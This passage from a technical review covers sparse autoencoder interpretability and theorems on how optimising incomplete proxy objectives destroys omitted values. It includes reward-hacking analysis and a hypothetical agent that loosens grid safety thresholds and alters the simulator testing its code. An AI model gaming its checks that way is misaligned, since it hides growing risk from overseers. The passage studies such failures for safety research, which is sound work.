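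Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect by training an SAE on four artificial features. It recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently. When a specific feature occurred only with a more general one, the SAE learned the absorbing solution for that pair and still recovered the other two. Even when the specific feature appeared without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both.

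They also found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones. One SAE for Google's Gemma-2-2B model has a latent that seems to detect words starting with S, but on the word "short", a latent specific to that word activates instead. Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter, and the effect disappeared once they removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent. Changing the SAE's width or sparsity altered how often absorption happened but did not eliminate it.

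This is a serious problem for using latents as detectors. A latent that seems to track deception could have similar gaps, and a researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate it most strongly wouldn't notice them.

### Splitting into ever finer features

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived a more general rule for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. In an optimal dictionary, no latent turns on only while another is active. A "labrador" latent therefore can't coexist with a "dog" latent that is active on every dog. A dictionary can avoid this conflict through absorption, where "dog" comes to mean "any dog that has no latent of its own", or through feature splitting, where a separate latent for each breed replaces "dog". Independent features satisfy the rule easily, which fits the results of Chanin and colleagues' experiment.

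A lack of hierarchy in an SAE is therefore not evidence that the network has no hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues found that a latent for base64 text (a way of writing data as letters and digits) split into several narrower ones in a larger SAE. Dorrell argues that SAEs would produce this split even if the network represented base64 as a single broad category.

The L1 penalty also doesn't limit how far features split. Suppose an activation consists of 3 units along one direction and 4 along another at right angles. Reconstructing it with two latents, one for each direction, gives an L1 penalty of 7. A single latent pointing in the direction of the activation gives a penalty of 5, by Pythagoras. An SAE with unlimited width can therefore minimize its loss by giving every distinct direction in the data its own latent. Each token then activates just one latent, but the dictionary is little more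 than a list of the data.

Dorrell checked the rule on an SAE trained on GPT-2 Small. Among 14 million pairs of latents, he found no violations on the kind of text used for training, but some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. The derivation ignores the limits of real encoders, and its conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Even so, counting violations looks like an easy way to check whether an SAE suits a new dataset.

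### Assumptions built into the encoder

Hindupur and colleagues found that each latent in a JumpReLU SAE, a variant that also sets small positive readings to zero, is active on one side of a flat boundary, as in a standard SAE. If a network places "cold", "warm" and "hot" in that order along a line, any flat boundary with "warm" on its active side also has "cold" or "hot" on that side, so no single latent can be active for "warm" alone.

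To test this, they trained SAEs on clusters of points in two dimensions and computed the F1 score of the best latent for each cluster. F1 penalizes both false alarms and misses, and equals 1 for a perfect match. Standard and JumpReLU SAEs scored 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate, but at most 0.5 on one that no straight line could.

TopK SAEs have more flexible boundaries, but they are limited by using the same K for every input. In another experiment, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions. A TopK SAE explained 80% of the variance in a cluster only when K was larger than the cluster's dimension, so a K just large enough for the lowest-dimensional cluster was too small for the others.

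Hindupur and colleagues designed an SAE called SpaDE to avoid both problems. Its latents respond to an activation's distance from a learned point, and the number of active latents can vary. It scored 1 on both two-dimensional clusters. But SpaDE relies on distance to separate concepts, and its latents can become too specialised. The experiments also used only mutually exclusive concepts, whereas a sentence can be about dogs, sarcastic and in French at once. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that no architecture suits every network, which leaves researchers to guess how the concepts are arranged before they look for them.

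### Curved features and neglected ones

*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) examines how curved or multi-dimensional features (feature manifolds), such as the days of the week, affect large SAEs.

Four latents at right angles are enough to reconstruct any point on a circle. But a point halfway between two of them needs both, for a total L1 penalty of 1.41, while a latent aimed directly at the point would have a penalty of 1. With eight evenly spaced latents, the penalty halfway between neighbours falls to 1.08, and with 24 it falls to 1.01. The SAE can therefore keep lowering its loss by adding latents around the circle, even though it has found only one feature.

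Those latents are then unavailable for anything else. Suppose a circular feature is present on 10% of tokens, and one more latent would reduce the loss on those tokens by 0.001, for an average gain of 0.0001 across all tokens. Using that latent for an undiscovered feature that occurs on one token in 100,000 might reduce the loss there by nearly 1, for an average gain of about 0.00001. Training would favour the circle by a factor of ten. This could matter for safety, since some of the behaviours researchers most want to detect may be rare.

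Michaud and colleagues model this more generally. In their model, the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to i^−(1+a), and n latents reduce the loss on a feature to n^−b. If b is larger than a, the number of features found grows in proportion to N, the number of latents. If b is smaller, it grows only as N^((1+b)/(1+a)). If a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, for example, ten times as many latents find only about 5.4 times as many features. In one simulation, where the most common feature was a manifold and every other feature needed a single latent, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

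Real SAEs may not behave this badly. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on artificial manifolds whose points also varied in distance from the centre, the SAEs did not tile the manifolds, and extra latents soon stopped helping. The model also assumes that different features never overlap and that absorption doesn't occur. Nobody knows the values of a and b for a real language model, and Michaud and colleagues leave open which case applies.

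### What the proposed repairs fix

To counter shrinking and vanishing, Cui and colleagues reweight the reconstruction loss so that errors count less in dimensions where many features overlap. They use variance to roughly identify these dimensions. On the language model Pythia-160M, reweighting raised an interpretability score from about 76% to 80%, averaged over layers. The score measures how well a language model can predict a latent's activity from a written description. This is indirect evidence of recovery, because nobody knows Pythia's true features. Reweighting also can't restore information that the activation has lost, such as when two features with strengths of 1.0 and 0.8 produce the same activation as they would with strengths of 0.2 and 0.

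Tang and colleagues use feature anchoring to address the problem of many equally good solutions. Anchoring ties some learned features to directions researchers already know. It improved recovery in their experiments, but it needs a trustworthy direction for each anchor.

Researchers have proposed the most fixes for absorption. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) notes that tied weights can prevent it. In the example above, tied weights would force a "dog" latent that writes animal + dog to read animal + dog too, so it would be active on cats.

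Matryoshka SAEs keep separate weights and change the loss. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train nested dictionaries of increasing size inside one SAE. Each dictionary adds latents to the one before it and must reconstruct the input on its own. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the "animal" latent. If that latent is inactive on a dog, the dictionary reconstructs nothing and has a squared error of 2. If it is active, the error is 1. When the nested losses count equally, this difference outweighs the reduction in the sparsity penalty from absorption unless the penalty's weight is above 1. As a side effect, the loss also favours distorting the "animal" direction, because the small dictionary reconstructs dogs better if that direction leans slightly towards "dog".

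The nested losses also help preserve broad features in wide dictionaries, which counteracts feature splitting. However, they don't guarantee the same features across training runs or sparsity levels, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out.

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the encoder. Each latent can have a parent, and it can be active only when its parent is. If "animal" is the parent of "dog" and is inactive on a dog, "dog" must be inactive too.

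Finding the right parents is difficult. Earlier work treated one latent as the parent of another if it was active almost whenever the other was. Cao and colleagues found that this rule identifies false parents. For example, a latent for times of day appeared to be the parent of one for political parties because it was weakly active on the same words. A latent that is active on 20% of all tokens can look like the parent of many others. They therefore also require the parent's direction to help reconstruct the child's concept, and they train with nested losses much like those of a Matryoshka SAE. Their SAEs matched or beat earlier designs on absorption and splitting and found more coherent parent-child pairs. But each latent can have only one parent in the tree, while many concepts belong to several categories. A guide dog is both a dog and an aid for blind people, so the SAE can protect at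 most one of the two broader latents from absorption by a "guide dog" latent.

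## Optimisation theory: what happens to the values an objective omits

When an SAE misses a feature, the network still has the feature, and only the researcher's understanding of the network is incomplete. A reward that omits something people value can do more harm, because a system that optimises the reward may use up whatever the omitted thing depended on. Economists have long known a version of this problem in employment contracts. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) traces it to a 1991 paper by Holmström and Milgrom about workers who shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

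### Where omitted attributes end up

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the state of the world as a set of L attributes, and people's true utility rises with each one. An AI system receives a proxy objective that depends on only J of these attributes and omits the other L − J. Raising any attribute uses some of a shared, limited budget of resources, and lowering it frees some. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

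They proved that if the system settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every omitted attribute is at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute were still above its floor in that state. The system could lower it slightly without changing the proxy, then raise the proxy by spending the freed resources on a listed attribute, so the state wouldn't be a maximum. This holds whichever attributes the designer lists and however the system optimises.

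Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the proxy includes only the first two. As the system optimised the proxy, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting value. The same happened when the proxy contained any other pair of attributes.

### Disastrous and merely costly omissions

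An attribute at its floor isn't necessarily a disaster. Suppose four attributes share 12 units of some resource, and true utility is the sum of their natural logarithms. The best allocation gives each attribute three units, for a utility of 4 ln 3 ≈ 4.39. If the proxy includes only two of the attributes and the floor is 0.01, the system leaves 0.01 units for each omitted attribute and gives 5.99 to each included one, so true utility is 2 ln 5.99 + 2 ln 0.01 ≈ −5.63.

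With square roots instead of logarithms and a floor of zero, the equal split has a utility of 4√3 ≈ 6.93, while optimising only two attributes gives 2√6 ≈ 4.90. The omission reduces utility by 29%, which is a real loss but not a catastrophe.

| Utility of each attribute | Floor | Equal split | Optimising two attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 1 | 4.39 | 3.22 |
| Logarithm | 0.01 | 4.39 | −5.63 |
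| Logarithm | 0.0001 | 4.39 | −14.84 |
| Square root | 0 | 6.93 | 4.90 |

The difference comes from how utility behaves when an attribute is nearly gone, not from diminishing returns alone, since both functions have them. The logarithm falls without limit as its input approaches zero, as utility might for something like breathable air, while the square root stops at zero. The floor also matters, because with a floor of 1 the omission does only limited harm even under logarithms.

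More resources barely help in the disastrous case, where utility is logarithmic. With 1,200 units instead of 12, the system would still leave 0.01 for each omitted attribute, and true utility would be 3.58, less than an equal split of 12 units achieves. With square roots instead of logarithms, it would be about 49. Listing more attributes doesn't help much either. If the proxy lists three of the four attributes, utility with logarithms, 12 units and a floor of 0.01 is −0.45.

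Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives the general condition for unlimited loss. For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u must be compact, which roughly means that moving far enough in any direction makes the state either infeasible or worse than u. If it is, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings true utility down to u or lower, provided an omitted attribute can fall low enough. They also show that diminishing returns guarantee compactness, given some technical conditions. But their model lets attributes take any negative value, and diminishing returns then imply that utility falls without limit as an attribute decreases. The square-root example avoids unlimited loss because its attributes cannot fall below zero.

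### Is the present state worth keeping?

The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) that this theorem shows only that optimising the proxy would be terrible if some floor were low enough. The actual floors may be high enough to prevent that outcome.

He also objects that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though proxies can clearly fail when there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the logarithmic example, multiplying the four attributes together instead of adding their logarithms ranks every state in the same order. The equal split then scores 81 and the state that maximises the proxy scores 0.0036. No state can score below zero, so the loss is no longer unlimited. The size of the loss therefore depends on the choice of numerical scale, which matters for decisions about risk but which a ranking of states doesn't determine.

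Neth's alternative condition, Actual Balance, needs only a ranking of states. It requires that some omitted attribute is currently above its floor, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. The first theorem then implies that optimising the proxy eventually makes things worse than doing nothing. For example, an academic department that maximises its publication count might gain by letting the significance of each paper fall slightly, but no number of papers would make up for losing significance altogether.

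Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting state. In the square-root example, an equal split scores 6.93 and the best state with any one attribute at zero scores 6, so the condition holds. If each attribute starts with only one unit and eight units are idle, utility starts at 4, below 6, and the condition fails. Optimising two attributes then raises utility to 4.90, so people end up better off, though well short of 6.93. With logarithms instead of square roots and a floor of 0.01 on each attribute, the same starting point scores 0, and optimising two attributes lowers utility to −5.63.

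The amount of value that already exists seems a better guide than compactness to when a short list of criteria is dangerous. An AI system that runs something already working well, such as a power grid, can destroy a lot if its reward leaves things out. A system that starts from almost nothing has less to destroy.

### Pressure, competition and by-products

The theorems describe where optimisation ends but not how fast it gets there. In the logarithmic example with eight idle units, a system that uses the idle units first raises true utility from 0 to 3.22. It then starts taking units from the omitted attributes. True utility is −1.06 when each of these is down to 0.1, and −5.63 when each is down to 0.01. This last step accounts for about half of the fall from the peak but raises the proxy by only 0.03, so a system that stopped slightly short of the maximum would do much less damage.

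The argument also assumes that the omitted values compete with the objective for resources. Many good properties of a chatbot's answer hardly compete. Politeness, for example, takes a few words and doesn't make the answer less accurate. If lowering politeness frees no resources, optimisation puts no pressure on it in either direction.

The argument is weaker still when attributes rise together. Suppose that each unit allocated to the first attribute also produces a unit of the third, and each unit allocated to the second also produces a unit of the fourth. A system that optimises only the first two then brings all four to 6, for a utility of 4 ln 6 ≈ 7.17, so omitting the other two loses no utility. The sparse reward is safe here because the world is low-dimensional, with four attributes but only two independent directions.

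Links between listed and omitted attributes can break under optimisation, as when a system rewarded for length adds padding instead of being more thorough. Neth notes that the first theorem also covers proxies made of things people don't value in themselves, because its proof doesn't assume that true utility rises with the listed attributes. An omission is harmless only if the system can't raise the listed attribute without also raising the omitted one, and records of people's past choices can't establish that.

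### Objectives that include every attribute

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that an objective can lead to bad outcomes even when it omits nothing people care about. The paper studies "tradeoff proxies", which increase with every attribute people care about but can exchange one attribute for another at the wrong rate. It proves a theorem about the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Some tradeoff proxy leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser to a state people would rate at η or below if and only if the frontier contains a state they would rate that low.

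In the logarithmic example, the worst state on the frontier has 11.97 units of one attribute and 0.01 of each of the others, for a utility of −11.33. This is worse than the result of omitting two attributes. Maximising the weighted sum 1.01a + b + c + d leads to this state. The sum includes all four attributes with almost equal weights, but a unit always adds slightly more to it when spent on a, so a gets as much as possible. The proxy's linear form causes more of the loss than its unequal weights. If the proxy adds logarithms instead, even a weight on a twice as large as the others gives an allocation of 4.8, 2.4, 2.4 and 2.4, with a true utility of 4.20 against the best possible 4.39.

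An objective that includes every value can still be unsafe, and completeness is not always the most important thing to get right. A rubric that adds up weighted scores has the dangerous linear shape, although capping each criterion's score limits how far a system can push that score.

Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI system that runs a restaurant and cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. Some tradeoff proxy leads it to serve as many meals as possible with no regard for satisfaction. But a tradeoff proxy can't lead to every bad outcome, because the optimiser always moves toward the frontier. In the 12-unit example, it would never leave all four attributes at 0.01. The worst feasible state is reachable only if no other feasible state is higher on every attribute or lower on every attribute, which Cross and colleagues regard as possible but not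 very natural.

They also consider proxies that match people's values on nearly every state of the world. If there are finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, a proxy could be wrong about only the worst state and still give it the top score. A railway junction with 20 two-way switches has about a million states, so agreement on 99.9999% of them would still allow this error. In a continuous world, such a proxy exists however strict the test of agreement is.

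These theorems show that harmful proxies exist, but not how likely training is to produce one. The proxy in the continuous proof matches human values almost everywhere but has a thin spike at the worst state, a construction that Cross and colleagues call unnatural. The theorems also assume unlimited optimising power, and the one about tradeoff proxies assumes a bounded set of feasible states.

An earlier paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), describes a more natural way for a reward to go wrong without omitting anything. People often choose things because of what they lead to, so a reward learned from their choices can assign value to the means itself. Suppose an agent waits about 100 steps in a neutral state, passes through an unpleasant state with a reward of −1 to reach a goal worth 20, and then starts again. If the learned reward for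 the unpleasant state is 1 instead of −1, the agent's learned reward averages about 0.2 per step if it pursues the goal, but 1 per step if it stays in the unpleasant state forever. So it stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible.

### How many bits a safe objective needs

In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) instead measure an objective by its information content, which is closer to description length than to sparsity. They consider objectives that depend only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and maximises its proxy perfectly.

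They define catastrophe using two reference points. One is the value of a policy that knows nothing about the environment or what people want, such as an untrained robot that falls over and lies there. The other is the value a highly capable agent would produce by maximising a reward unrelated to human preferences, which they expect to be far worse. An outcome is catastrophic if its value is below a threshold between the two. A follow-up paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), uses the value when there is no agent as its upper reference point and interprets catastrophe as the undoing of benefits that past human activity has built up. This is close to the concern behind Neth's Actual Balance.

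*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* proves that a safe proxy must carry at least

(1/p) × D(v ‖ w)

bits of information about what people want. Here v is the safety threshold, and w is slightly above the value of optimising an unrelated reward. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how different two probabilities are. An agent that tries to bring about one particular outcome succeeds with some probability, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest such probability for any outcome. If p is small, the proxy has to rank a great many outcomes correctly, because most of the good ones will turn out to be unavailable.

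With v at 0.5 and w at 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, a safe proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or about 500 megabytes. The dataset that Yao and colleagues used has 76,300 comparisons, which supply at most 76,300 bits. Marklund and colleagues expect the requirement to be far larger in practice, because they think specifying even one safe outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes.

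The theorem depends on the assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. People's values then amount to a giant table of unrelated entries. The theorem doesn't apply to values with more structure, such as a weighted sum of known features, where 8,000 bits were enough for a thousand weights.

Marklund and colleagues partly address this with a second theorem that groups outcomes by reward. The formula stays the same, but p becomes the chance of reaching a group instead of a single outcome. They argue that p may remain tiny, assuming that the outcomes in a group are either all attainable or all unattainable. This seems too pessimistic for broad groups. A competent operator can probably keep a power grid running for a year one way or another, even if any exact sequence of events is very unlikely. If p were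 0.5 for such a group, the bound would be only 8 bits.

One possible reply is that "the grid keeps running" covers outcomes with different rewards. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that reduces outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alters the simulator that tests its code. The grid keeps running for a while, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. The number of bits a safe objective needs depends on how finely we have to divide outcomes before each group is uniformly good or bad, which the theorem does not determine.

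### Changing the objective and limiting its effects

One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to make the system hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a gain in true utility. In the logarithmic example with eight idle units, the system would give those units to the two listed attributes and stop at a utility of 3.22. This remedy is difficult to apply because the system has to avoid affecting many attributes that nobody has written down. Existing methods approximate it by penalising changes to the world as a whole, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that holding the omitted attributes constant will remain hard to do reliably.

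The other remedy is to update the proxy during optimisation. This guarantees nothing if the system can waste resources, because it could destroy a lot of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before anyone reacts. The remedy therefore assumes an efficient system, which lowers an omitted attribute only to benefit a listed one. The designer calculates each attribute's sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it, and lists the attributes with the highest values. Small steps are then certain to raise true utility, and the designer updates the list before the system goes too far.

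In the logarithmic example, an attribute with s units has a sensitivity of 1/s. At an allocation of 5, 5, 1 and 1, the sensitivity is 0.2 for the first two attributes and 1 for the last two, so the designer lists the last two in the objective. If the system moves units equally from the first two to the last two, all four reach 3 units and have the same sensitivity. The designer should switch the system off at that point, because it would otherwise keep taking from the first two until they reached their minimum.

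Combining both remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, the designer lists only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the system holds all the others constant. True utility then converges to its maximum if returns are diminishing and costs don't fall as attributes increase. A list of two attributes can therefore be enough at any step, however many attributes people value, as long as the designer keeps updating it.

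Neth objects that this requires the designer to measure every attribute and its effect on true utility. People use proxies because they can't do this, and a designer who could might as well optimise true utility directly. He suggests optimising the best available proxy, stopping when things start getting worse, and then looking for a better one. This requires knowing only whether true utility is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to tell when the harm is delayed or has several possible causes. The system must also let people switch it off.

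Other remedies limit the optimisation. Marklund and colleagues discuss stopping training early and keeping a system's behaviour close to that of a safe starting model. They prove that for any amount of information about human preferences, however small, there is a proxy and a level of optimisation pressure that beat the uninformed policy on average. The theorem assumes that policies which look equally good in advance can differ in quality. It doesn't show how to find the right level of pressure, and reducing pressure means giving up some of the benefits of a capable system. They would therefore also like agents to keep learning people's preferences after deployment.

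Cross and colleagues favour designs such as the quantilizer, which picks at random from the actions the proxy ranks in the top few per cent instead of taking the highest-ranked one. If one action in a billion is a disaster that the proxy ranks first, a quantilizer that draws evenly from the top 1% picks it about once in ten million tries, while a maximiser picks it every time. This works well against isolated errors like the thin spike, but less well against an omitted attribute, because nearly all of the actions in the top 1% may neglect it.

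## Tests of sparse dictionaries against known answers, random baselines and simple probes

Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so researchers can't check an SAE's dictionary against one. Instead, they have trained SAEs on artificial activations built from known features, and compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones. On real models, they have examined what SAEs fail to reconstruct and whether SAEs beat simpler tools at practical tasks.

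### Artificial data with known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 features present at a time. They tested four kinds of SAE: TopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK, which works like TopK but fixes only the average number of active latents per input. Every SAE had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number present.

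In the first test, all features were equally common. The BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The TopK SAE, however, recovered 99.9% of the features.

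TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the dictionary. The activations were sparse by construction, so the other three failures came from training and are not evidence against sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues think that TopK's hard limit on the number of active features per input leaves less room for training to settle on another solution.

Some features in real text are far more common than others. In a second test, the most common features appeared in about one input in 16 and the rarest in one in 316,000. Each of the four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others only 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

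The two percentages can differ so much because common features make up most of any activation. With these frequencies, the most common 7% of features account for half of all appearances, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. An SAE can therefore reconstruct typical inputs fairly well while missing most of the features.

Features in these tests occurred independently, which makes them easier to recover. TopK also did best on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active latents, it explained 90% of the variance, and true features had an average cosine similarity of 0.64 with their closest latents. A Matryoshka SAE, whose nested design is meant to prevent absorption, explained 77% of the variance and had an average similarity of 0.31.

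### Setting L0 too low

Korznikov and colleagues could set L0 correctly because they had made the data, but for a language model, researchers have to guess the right value. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied what happens when the guess is wrong.

Their smallest example has five features at right angles. Each is present 40% of the time, so two are present on average, and the first feature tends to occur together with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five correctly. With an L0 of 1.8 (BatchTopK allows fractions), the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first, even though training had started from the correct dictionary. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, these latents picked up a negative amount of it. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a small negative amount of the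 Harry Potter feature.

Mixing features lowers the error when there are too few latents for each feature to have its own. Suppose only one latent can be active, and feature A is present on 80% of the tokens that have feature B. A latent that writes only B leaves a squared error of 1 whenever A is present, an average of 0.8. A latent that writes B plus 0.8 of A lowers the average to 0.16.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 present on average. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE they built by hand from the true directions. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the true dictionary, although their latents barely resembled the true features. An L0 that was too low damaged every latent, but at an L0 of 18 many were still correct.

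This undermines the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction against L0 and prefer the design that reconstructs best. Someone using this method at a low L0 would reject the correct dictionary.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also propose a way to find the right L0. In a correct dictionary, most latents stand for features that are absent from any given input, so their directions should barely overlap with its activation. Mixed latents overlap with many more inputs. The researchers rank all these overlaps, take one well down the list as the score, and choose the L0 that minimizes it. In the 50-feature example, the score was lowest at an L0 of 11, the true value. In SAEs trained on real language models, single latents also identified concepts best at the L0 with the lowest score. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

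If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, language models are sparse, but less so than SAE users have assumed. Their score doesn't prove that a single true L0 exists, though, because it could have a minimum even if none did. The right L0 is also not enough for an SAE to succeed, since all four of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs had it and three still failed. Crowding probably explains the difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's 50 features fit into 100 dimensions at right angles, while Korznikov and colleagues' 3,200 features have to overlap in 100 dimensions.

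### Partly random dictionaries

Researchers judge SAEs on real models by indirect tests. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE would do on these tests if training couldn't freely set its directions. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, along with three kinds of restricted version. In the first, the decoder directions stayed at random values. In the second, they could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. In the third, the encoder directions, which determine when each latent responds, stayed random.

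The probing test trains a simple classifier to recognise a concept, such as the sentiment of a review, from the one or five most relevant latents. Guessing scores 0.5. The editing test changes latents to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, while it still says that people in Paris speak French. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with an L0 of 160:

| Version | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
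|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

A fourth test measures how well a written description predicts a latent's activity. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the version with a nearly random decoder scored 0.88. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

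So a readable description, or a latent that picks out a concept, is weak evidence that the SAE has found a feature of the network. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the probing scores to chance, since among tens of thousands of latents some will match almost any concept. They also cite a 2025 paper by Heap and colleagues, which found that SAEs produce interpretable latents even when the language model has random weights and so has learned nothing.

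The results are less damaging to SAEs than the paper's headline comparison suggests, because no single handicapped version matched the trained SAE on everything. The 0.69 for probing comes from the random decoder and the 0.73 for editing from the nearly random one. Across two models and three layers, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons and did significantly better in 41 of 60 comparisons on single-latent probing and editing. Three training runs per version are too few to conclude from the other 19 that learning makes no difference.

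The nearly random decoder can also still learn a good deal. A cosine similarity of 0.8 lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a similarity of about 0.6 with any feature. Two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues allowed a turn of only 18 degrees, the editing score fell to 0.68, and with a fully random decoder it fell to 0.55. Learned directions therefore do seem to matter for editing, at least in this layer.

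Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation, not a verdict against SAEs. That seems right, because tests that random directions nearly pass can't confirm or refute the sparsity assumption.

### The part that SAEs can't reconstruct

Wider SAEs reconstruct activations better, but the error seems to level off above zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) investigates what the remaining error consists of, using published SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and about 247,000 activations.

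Engels and colleagues first tried to predict an SAE's error from the activation with a linear map. If an SAE has no latent for some direction, its error includes the activation's component along that direction, which a linear map can predict exactly. Depending on the SAE, the map predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error. They call this part linear error and the rest nonlinear error.

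In the middle layers, with L0 held fixed, the linear error shrank as SAEs got wider, but the nonlinear error stayed about the same. This suggests that wider SAEs improve by learning features that narrower ones missed, and that the nonlinear error contains few such features. To check, Engels and colleagues trained a new SAE on each type of error. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, against 54% for the one trained on linear error, and its latents were about 5 percentage points less interpretable.

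Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction makes the model worse at predicting the next token, and adding either kind of error back improved its predictions roughly in proportion to the size of that error. Errors were also concentrated on the same tokens in small and large SAEs, so a wider dictionary doesn't help much with the inputs that a narrow one handles badly.

The persistent nonlinear error may mean that part of the activation isn't sparse, but it doesn't prove this. The error is the activation minus the SAE's output, so some of the nonlinearity could come from the SAE itself. A better method of choosing which latents to activate reduced the total error by 3–5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged, so the encoder's choices are probably not the main cause. A poor dictionary could still be the main cause. In Korznikov and colleagues' second artificial test, everything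 was sparse and linear, but the SAEs still left about 29% of the variance unexplained.

### Latents that are active all the time

The dictionaries themselves provide better evidence of dense content. SAEs are designed to find rare features, yet they usually contain some latents that are active on 10–50% of tokens. Some researchers treated these dense latents as training artifacts and added penalties to remove them.

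Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents are an artifact of SAE training. They took an SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, found the subspace its dense latents span, deleted it from the model's activations, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead deleted the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAE learned dense latents again. The density therefore comes from the model's activations, not from SAE training.

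Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. A latent can't have a negative activation, so an SAE needs two of them to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Sun and colleagues identified what several of these quantities do:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. Position is relevant to every prediction, so it makes sense for the network to represent it on every token.
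- Others are linked to the model's uncertainty about the next token. Deleting one such pair made the model's predictions more certain.
- In the last layer, some promote next tokens that start with a particular letter.

Another group of pairs, in the middle layers, seems to track whichever topics are active in the current text. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one document, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked a language model judge which side of the pair the new text resembled. For the 11 pairs that steered best, the judge was unsure in 2–5% of cases when its examples came from the same document, but in 53–80% when they came from other documents. If these directions change meaning with context, they violate another assumption behind SAEs, that each dictionary entry has one fixed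 meaning.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents. They suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

Dense latents show that not every feature is rare, but few features may still be present at once. Suppose that 24 directions are active on every token, and that each token also activates another 60 from a pool of 70,000. Each activation is then a sum of 84 directions out of about 70,000, which is still very sparse. But in a dictionary with an L0 of 32, the 24 permanent directions would leave only eight active latents to represent the other 60 features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that latents mix features in this situation.

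### A dense channel beside the sparse one

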